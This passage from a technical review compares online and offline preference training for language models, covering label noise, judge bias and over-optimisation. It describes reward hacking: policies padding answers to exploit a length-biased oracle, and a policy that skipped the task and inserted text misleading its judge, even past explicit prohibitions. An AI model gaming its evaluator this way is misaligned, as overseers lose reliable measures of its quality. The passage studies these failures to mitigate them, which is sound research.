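This design controls for the labeller better than most, because the offline arm also learned from the starting model's own responses, judged by the same checker or reward model. The arms may still have differed in their reference policy π_ref, which in some runs was updated whenever the generator was. This allows more drift, as with REBEL. Without this update, the mathematics runs were more likely to collapse into very short answers. On general instructions, responses grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model favoured length, so the researchers chose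 checkpoints by a length-normalised reward.

Other evidence suggests that small delays are harmless. When Tang and colleagues shuffled their saved online data only locally, performance held steady up to a certain amount of shuffling and then dropped sharply. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with 16 updates per batch of new responses and compared this with 128. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 63.0% to 60.4%. They take this as evidence that staying close to on-policy is critical, but the 128-update version also dropped the KL penalty. Dropping the penalty alone reduced accuracy to 61.4%, so at most one percentage point of the loss is due to the longer delay.

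Semi-online training saves time because the generator can produce all the responses for an interval in parallel while its weights stay fixed. The saving grows with s and matters most for large models, for which generation takes a lot of compute.

### Fresher pairs or more labels

Most online runs collect new labels as they go, so they end up with more labels than offline runs. Kim and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem. They first trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, sampling and labelling a new pair for every prompt in each round. The offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs. GPT-5-mini judged the summaries against those of the starting model.

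Over five repetitions, on-policy DPO improved substantially, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. Both used the same oracle and number of training passes, but the on-policy runs used five times as many labelled pairs. The experiment therefore shows that new pairs are better than repeated ones, but not whether the new pairs have to come from the updated policy. An offline run with five pairs per prompt from the starting model might also have kept improving.

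Their second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Besides DPO and REBEL, it tested preference distillation, which is DPO with probabilities computed from the reward model instead of 0/1 labels. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%.

| Method | After one on-policy round | After the last on-policy round | After the same number of offline passes |
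|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (3 rounds) | 39.8% | 45.4% | 41.3% |
| Preference distillation (3 rounds) | 37.9% | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| REBEL (5 rounds) | 40.8% | 42.9% | 33.9% |

The first on-policy round is effectively a pass of offline training, because all its pairs come from the starting model. For DPO, that round adds 7.9 points and the later rounds add another 5.6, while repeated offline passes end only 1.4 points above the first round. For the other two methods, the offline runs finish below the score reached after one on-policy round. This looks like overfitting to the repeated pairs, although differences in the training schedule may also have contributed.

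The gain was also largely confined to the chat benchmark. After three rounds or passes, online and offline DPO both scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Offline DPO was slightly ahead on the ARC science questions (65.6% against 64.5%) and on TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%), while online DPO was slightly ahead on school mathematics.

For the IPO loss, the shuffled-data test is strong evidence that more labels don't explain the whole gap between online and offline sampling, because shuffling removed most of the online advantage without changing the number of labels. The results with the frozen generator in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* support the same conclusion, if the generator kept producing new responses throughout the offline runs. In the sampler experiments described earlier, sampling from the current policy instead of π_ref also improved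 results with the same reward model.

None of these studies equalised total compute. Online methods use extra compute to generate and judge responses. Training an offline method for longer on the same pairs seems a poor use of that compute, based on Tang and colleagues' longer runs and Kim and colleagues' repeated passes. A fairer comparison would use it to give the offline method a larger dataset of responses sampled from the starting model.

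### A better labeller

An online method that has only a fixed set of human labels can fit a preference model to them and use it to judge new responses, as in Song and colleagues' analysis. The model can't contain more information about preferences than the labels do, but it may be easier to learn from. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that this greater ease of learning accounts for much of the online advantage.

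The experiments started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used dialogues from HH-RLHF. A gold reward model based on Mistral-7B labelled the data and scored the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a preference model fitted to the original labels chose the best and the worst. Offline and iterative DPO used the same gold labels, the same total number of prompts and the same optimiser settings.

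Their alternative, DP3O, keeps the dataset's original pairs, so it needs no new responses. It replaces the winner's label of 1 with a weighted average of that label and the preference model's probability for the winner. If that probability is 0.7 and the weights are equal, the target is 0.85.

They also varied the source of the preferences within iterative training. The next table gives the average of the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

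| Source of preferences | Dataset's pairs | New pairs over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original 0/1 labels | 63.3% | – |
| Policy's own implied preferences | – | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model, 0/1 labels | – | 72.7% |
| Separate preference model, probabilities | 68.0% | 74.3% |

The choice of labeller and the use of new pairs matter about equally. With new pairs, replacing the policy's implied preferences with those of a separate preference model adds 5.9 points. When both versions use the preference model's probabilities, new pairs add 6.3 points. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best and worst of eight responses, which gives a stronger contrast than the dataset's original pairs.

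In this experiment, DP3O closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. With larger models, the improvement over offline DPO was smaller. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B.

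Zhang and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model learns preferences better than a policy trained on the same labels because the policy is too flexible. A reward model adds a small output layer that gives each response one score, while a policy's implied reward is a sum of log-ratios over every token. To test this, they trained both on random labels, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The policy memorised the labels almost perfectly, but the reward model's loss stayed close to that of random guessing. A policy trained with DPO can therefore fit noise in the labels that a reward model would average out.

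The kind of label may also matter. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge give numerical rewards instead of choosing between two responses, and found that the rewards agreed more closely with human judgments. Their method outperformed online training on AI preferences, but it also changed the loss to a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone.

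However, a better labeller can't explain every gap. Kim and colleagues used the same reward model to label online and offline pairs, as did *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, and online training was still well ahead in both. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, shuffled data labelled by the preference model did little better than the original dataset on most tasks.

### Negative examples from the model itself

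Lowering the probability of a bad response changes a model's behaviour only if the model would otherwise produce it. Removing a mistake the policy makes 20% of the time can free up to 20 percentage points of probability for better answers, while removing one it makes once in 10,000 samples frees almost nothing. Online sampling finds the policy's common mistakes automatically.

Tang and colleagues found that the winning responses in the original dataset became less likely in every run, with the steepest fall offline. Offline training can still reduce its loss if the losing responses become less likely even faster, but this is less useful because the probability taken from both goes to responses that the data don't compare.

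If fresh samples are needed to push down losing responses, a loss that doesn't push them down should be less sensitive to the order of the data. Tang and colleagues tested a loss that only increases the log-probability of the winner. With this loss, training on shuffled online data matched online training, whereas with IPO it had fallen well short on most tasks. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the negative half of a contrastive update needs responses from the current policy. But even without the negative half, a gap between the original dataset and online sampling remained on two of the three tasks, so the negative half is only part of the explanation.

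Tang and colleagues' tests of different offline datasets are consistent with this. They paired responses from the starting model, an online policy after 800 steps and the same policy after 4,000 steps. Pairs with one response from the starting model worked much better than pairs from steps 800 and 4,000. Simply making the two responses more different did not help. In the better dataset, the starting model's response presumably lost in most pairs, so the policy began by learning from its own rejected responses. But the results could equally mean that one of the two responses, whether preferred or rejected, has to be close to what the policy writes.

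ReNCE uses the model's incorrect answers more fully. For each problem it samples eight answers, and for each correct one it increases

exp(s(y)) / ( exp(s(y)) + Σ exp(s(y')) ),

where y' runs over the incorrect answers. Here s(y) is β times the log-ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch, plus a small margin based on the reward. Each correct answer therefore competes with all the incorrect ones at once.

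| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 60.3% |
| DAPO, a refined version of GRPO | 61.8% |
| ReNCE | 63.0% |

ReNCE's lead of 5.2 points over semi-online DPO comes partly from stricter filtering of the training problems. ReNCE was trained only on problems where at least half of the answers were wrong, while the DPO baseline excluded only problems where all the answers were equally good. With a filter like the baseline's, ReNCE fell to 58.9%. When Zhang and Stratos compared the losses using the same strict filter and no margin, the ReNCE loss scored 62.9% and the pairwise loss 60.2%. Part of this 2.7-point difference could be noise, because it comes mainly from the AIME competition tests, where one problem is worth more than three points.

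Averaging the pairwise loss over every correct–incorrect pair scored 60.2%, the same as using one random pair per problem. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* likewise found no substantial benefit from using all the pairs. ReNCE's advantage, if real, must therefore come from how it weights the incorrect answers, not simply from using more of them.

Every method in the ReNCE comparison used the model's own recent incorrect responses as negatives, and none trained offline. The experiment can therefore help show how to use these negatives, but not whether they work better than others. Testing that would require keeping the winning responses fixed and replacing the losing ones with responses from another model, which neither Zhang and Stratos nor Tang and colleagues did.

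### Where offline training matches or beats online training

On Chat Arena, the gap between online and offline training was often small. Increasing the policy to 3 billion parameters roughly closed the gap, and with the loss that uses only winning responses, offline training was slightly better at high KL divergence. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning responses may be enough on this dataset. If a dataset already contains responses much better than the model's own, the model may have little need to find good ones by sampling.

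Offline training can also win when the labels are noisy. Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the gold preferences before training and compared average win rates:

| Share of preferences reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

At 30% label noise, iterative DPO still beat ordinary offline DPO but not DP3O. At 45%, a response that the gold model would prefer with probability 0.8 is labeled the winner only 53% of the time, so the labels contain very little information. At this noise level, iterative DPO got worse in every round, from 19.3% after the first to 11.3% after the third, and its final policy beat the starting model on only 17% of prompts.

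This is probably because iterative DPO converts an unreliable preference model's predictions into 0/1 labels, trains on them, and then uses the same model to judge the results. Offline DPO uses the noisy labels only once, on responses that the policy did not choose. DP3O benefits from keeping the model's probabilities, which stay close to ½ when the model is uncertain.

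## When the fixed oracle is wrong

Collecting more labels averages out an oracle's random errors but not its systematic ones. Systematic errors favour the same kind of response every time, so they change the policy that training converges to.

### Random flips

Suppose that a share ε of the labels come out reversed, at random and regardless of the responses. The probability that the label favours y then changes from p to p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so

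p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

If the oracle flips each label at random with probability ε, every preference shrinks towards ½ by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the expected win-rate gradient keeps its direction. Online IPO reaches the same policy as it would with an accurate oracle and a penalty weight of β/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 25%, the effective penalty doubles, and a developer can undo this by halving β. The gradient estimates remain noisier, however. In the earlier two-response example, estimating the gradient to within a tenth takes about 2,550 labelled pairs instead of 560.

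Flipped labels also distort DPO somewhat, because they shrink large log-odds by a greater proportion than small ones. At the same flip rate, a preference of 0.8 loses 55% of its log-odds and a preference of 0.99 loses 77%.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, is inconsistent. They prove that under DPO, IPO and three variants built for noisy data, a reversed label's influence on the policy does not vanish as the reward gap it contradicts grows. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, in effect multiplies each label's gradient by σ(βh)^γ, where h is the margin in favour of the labelled winner and γ > 0. A label to which the policy assigns very low probability therefore has little effect on training.

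R-DPO, one of the variants, fails this strict criterion, even though its average loss equals the loss on clean labels when the developer knows the flip rate. Hölder-DPO does not need the flip rate, but it identifies mistakes by their conflict with the pattern in the other labels, so it treats a bias that most labels share as clean data.

### A bonus for length

Suppose the oracle adds a bonus of 1 per 100 extra words to each response's true reward. A is a brief answer, B is a thorough one with 100 extra words, and C is a padded one with 400 extra words. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the oracle's scores are 0, 2 and 3. Under Bradley–Terry, the oracle prefers C to B with probability 0.73, while the true rewards give a probability of 0.12. A thousand oracle labels on this pair would estimate the 0.73 with a standard error of 0.014, but they would not correct the error caused by the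 length bonus.

The table shows the best policy for the oracle's reward at several penalty weights.

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL from reference | Oracle's average reward | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.51, 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.23, 0.70, 0.07 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.03, 0.77, 0.20 | 1.23 | 2.13 | 0.57 |
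| 0.2 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.84 | 3.61 | 2.84 | −0.67 |

At first, both the oracle's reward and the true reward rise, because B beats A with or without the bonus. Once the policy rarely produces A, it can raise the oracle's reward further only by replacing B with C, which lowers the true reward below its starting value. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

A persistent error in the oracle does not always make true quality fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a score that equals true quality plus a fixed, independent error. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, so true quality keeps rising. It falls only if the error grows in the direction the policy moves, as the length bonus does.

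### Why online sampling can amplify the error

Online sampling fits the oracle more closely than a fixed dataset does, including the oracle's errors. If the pairs come from the reference policy, only about 2% of them contain C, so an offline learner gets little information about it. Of the pairs sampled from the policy trained with β = 0.2, 97% contain C. With unlimited labels, both learners would reach the same policy here because the oracle obeys Bradley–Terry, but the offline learner picks up the oracle's preference for padding more slowly.

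The oracle's error is also largest on responses that developers have rarely seen. They train and check a reward model on responses from early policies, and a sample of 100 responses from the reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no C. The average length bonus is 0.33 under the reference policy and 3.5 under the policy trained with β = 0.2.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this shift makes the estimate of the reward model's parameters inconsistent, which makes the estimate of the policy gradient inconsistent too. Its method repeatedly refits the reward model to the old labels, using importance weights to correct for the shift. The method needs no new labels and led to better policies in the paper's experiments. But it relies on the few old pairs that resemble the new responses,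 and it cannot help if the raters themselves favoured longer responses.

### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO. The gold reward rose and later fell, and with d = √KL it followed

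R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. (The paper writes α and β.) According to this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting value once the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL.

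Policies trained with direct losses show a similar curve, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with offline DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL grew. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so length was not the only feature the policies over-optimised.

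Unlike in reward-model training, the cause here is that no oracle scores the new responses and the fixed pairs do not determine the probabilities of those responses, as explained in the discussion of fixed datasets.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, blame the implicit penalty, which approximates the KL divergence only near π_ref. On pairs from π_ref, the gradient of ½h² averages to

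2 E_ref[ u(y) s(y) ] + 2 KL(π_ref ‖ π) E_ref[ s(y) ],

where u is the log-ratio, s is the score function and E_ref averages over responses from π_ref. They read the second term as pushing down winners and losers alike. That reading is doubtful, because the average of u under π_ref is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the first term contains an equal and opposite push. What remains is twice the covariance of u and s. It evens out the log-ratios of the sampled responses but does nothing to stop them all from falling together, which still leaves room for probability to leak to responses outside the data.

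One remedy weights each pair by the probability of both responses under the policy relative to π_ref, and caps the weights to limit their variance. In experiments, this reduced over-optimisation, especially with weak penalties.

### Does online training over-optimise more?

In the controlled comparison by Tang and colleagues, online training reached higher peak performance than offline training and generally did better at equal KL, even though its preference model was imperfect. This is evidence against a simple version of the amplification argument.

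The comparison of peaks is the stronger evidence. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise, because a policy can move far from its starting point in directions unrelated to reward. Such movement may account for much of an offline policy's KL.

The benefit of online sampling depends on how accurate the oracle is. In the earlier experiment with reversed preferences, online training lost its lead once enough labels were wrong. Online sampling gives the oracle more influence over the policy, which helps as long as the oracle is right about most of the responses the policy later produces.

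### Language models as judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the proxy-and-gold design with modern judges. They trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on scores from a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some Qwen3 judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters online against the judges.

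Every policy trained against a judge that scored responses directly ended up severely over-optimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. With a larger judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the gold judge for each prompt did not prevent the fall.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict whether policies trained against it would score well with the gold judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet only the policies trained against the reasoning judge earned high scores from the gold judge.

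Those scores reflected another failure, because the Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to avoid the task and add text that misled the judge into approving the response. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used this strategy. It worked on the gold judge even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to forbid it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to the baseline's about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had expected their own models to be too weak for such adversarial strategies, and had cautioned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models could use them.

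The successful reasoning judges had also trained on the gold judge's reasoning. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone produced the familiar decline. One plausible explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learn its blind spots, so a policy that exploits one judge exploits both.

The result also holds for pairwise oracles. Liu and colleagues trained policies on each response's average win rate against the rest of its group, which is the weight in the all-pairs estimator. The judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to severe over-optimisation, and training with the reasoning judge produced another adversarial policy. Pairwise training took about six times as long as training with single scores. The study did not test offline training,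 so it does not show whether a fixed dataset would have been safer.

A developer could test a judge for the flaws a policy is likely to find. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) predicts, before any reinforcement learning, which of a judge's known flaws a policy will exploit. Such screening can only cover flaws that someone has already described.

### An objective that allows for error

Li and colleagues build the possibility of error into the objective itself. They allow the true preference probability P to differ from the oracle's p by up to ρ on every pair, and minimise the worst resulting value of the SAIL loss, which is online DPO without the frozen sampler. The worst case has an exact formula:

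1. For one pair, let ℓ₁ = −log σ(βh) be the loss if y wins and ℓ₀ = −log σ(−βh) the loss if y' wins. The expected loss is Pℓ₁ + (1 − P)ℓ₀, a straight line in P.
2. A straight line is highest at one end of an interval. The worst P is therefore p + ρ or p − ρ, which adds ρ|ℓ₁ − ℓ₀| to the loss.
3. Since σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z, the difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ is −βh, and the added loss is ρβ|h|.
4. The limit ρ applies to each pair separately, so the worst case can occur on all pairs at once. Averaging over pairs from the policy gives

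L_robust = L_SAIL + ρβ E|h|.

The worst-case oracle always lowers the preference for whichever response the policy favours. With two responses and a frozen sampler, the best margin h would satisfy σ(βh) = p − ρ when p exceeds ½ + ρ, and would be zero when p is within ρ of ½. With ρ = 0.1, a preference of 0.8 counts as 0.7 and a preference of 0.55 has no effect. A KL penalty shrinks weak preferences but doesn't cancel them. SAIL's moving sampler changes the numbers somewhat. For p = 0.8, β = 1 and a uniform reference, the robust optimum gives the better response 67% of the time, against 72% for ordinary SAIL.

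The average of |h| is not convex, because the policy also determines which pairs are averaged. Li and colleagues show that adding a large enough quadratic term makes it convex when the set of responses is finite, the parameter set is bounded, and the policy's logits are linear in known, bounded features. They also assume that the SAIL loss is smooth. Projected stochastic gradient descent then brings the expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of the objective below ε with about 1/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors.

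A small gradient of this kind means that the parameters are close to a nearly stationary point, which need not be good. In the same two-response problem, suppose the parameters allow margins of up to 3 in either direction. A policy that gives the worse response 95% of the time is then stationary, because moving back towards the reference would at first raise the loss. It rarely produces a mixed pair, so its penalty is almost zero. Small steps from the reference would lead away from this policy, but the theorem does not rule it out.

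The assumptions about the oracle are more restrictive. Its preferences must follow Bradley–Terry, every probability must lie between some δ and 1 − δ, and ρ must be smaller than δ. The theory doesn't cover a judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair, because then δ = 0. In the length example, the oracle prefers C to A with probability 0.95, so ρ must be below 0.05, but the oracle's error on B and C is 0.61. The penalty also doesn't depend on the direction of the bias, so it limits how far the policy follows the oracle on any pair, whether the oracle is right or wrong.

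Li and colleagues tested the method on synthetic prompts with 12 candidate responses each and an oracle biased towards an irrelevant style. With ρ = 0.075 and β = 0.1, the robust method lowered the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, and E|h| fell from 0.49 to 0.0025. The loss under the true oracle rose slightly, from 0.6923 to 0.6931. This matches the loss of an untrained reference policy, which is log 2 under any oracle, so the robust policy resisted the bias by learning almost nothing.

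### What the other remedies cost

A stronger KL penalty has the same drawback in milder form. In the length example, raising β from 0.2 to 1 lifts the true reward from −0.67 to 0.64, but β = 0.2 with an unbiased oracle would have achieved 0.98. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, although they caution that this may be sensitive to the settings. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. Choosing β or the stopping point also requires judgments more reliable than the oracle's.

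An ensemble of oracles helps where its members disagree, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. If five judges add length bonuses of between 0.8 and 1.2 per hundred words, the lowest scores are 2.2 for C, the padded answer, and 1.8 for B, so C still wins. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that averaging the scores of successive reward models gave no significant gain over using the latest one. Ensembles did better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million, particularly when the policy optimised the lowest score. Every member must score every response, so compute and memory grow with the size of the ensemble.

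Fresh labels directly address the shift in responses. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by b d log k. Each extra round therefore adds less than the one before.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed, with most of the improvement in the first three rounds, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive there even when the reward model's training set was no larger than in the first round, so the benefit did not come only from having more labels, although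 keeping all the labels worked best.

Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice, though it discards the earlier training. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had improved.

Lambert puts the cost of a human preference at a dollar or more, so four such rounds would cost at least $4,000, and a large model would need far more labels. Human raters can also share the bias. If they prefer padded answers, each new reward model will learn the same preference.

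Refreshing the oracle also removes the fixed objective that the earlier convergence results depend on. When a new reward model changes p(y ≻ y'), the stationary point moves, so a guarantee for one round does not carry over to the next. If the labels come from a stable pool of raters, the ultimate target is still fixed, but a convergence proof must account for errors in both the reward model and the policy. The result for the average policy in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* is a partial exception.
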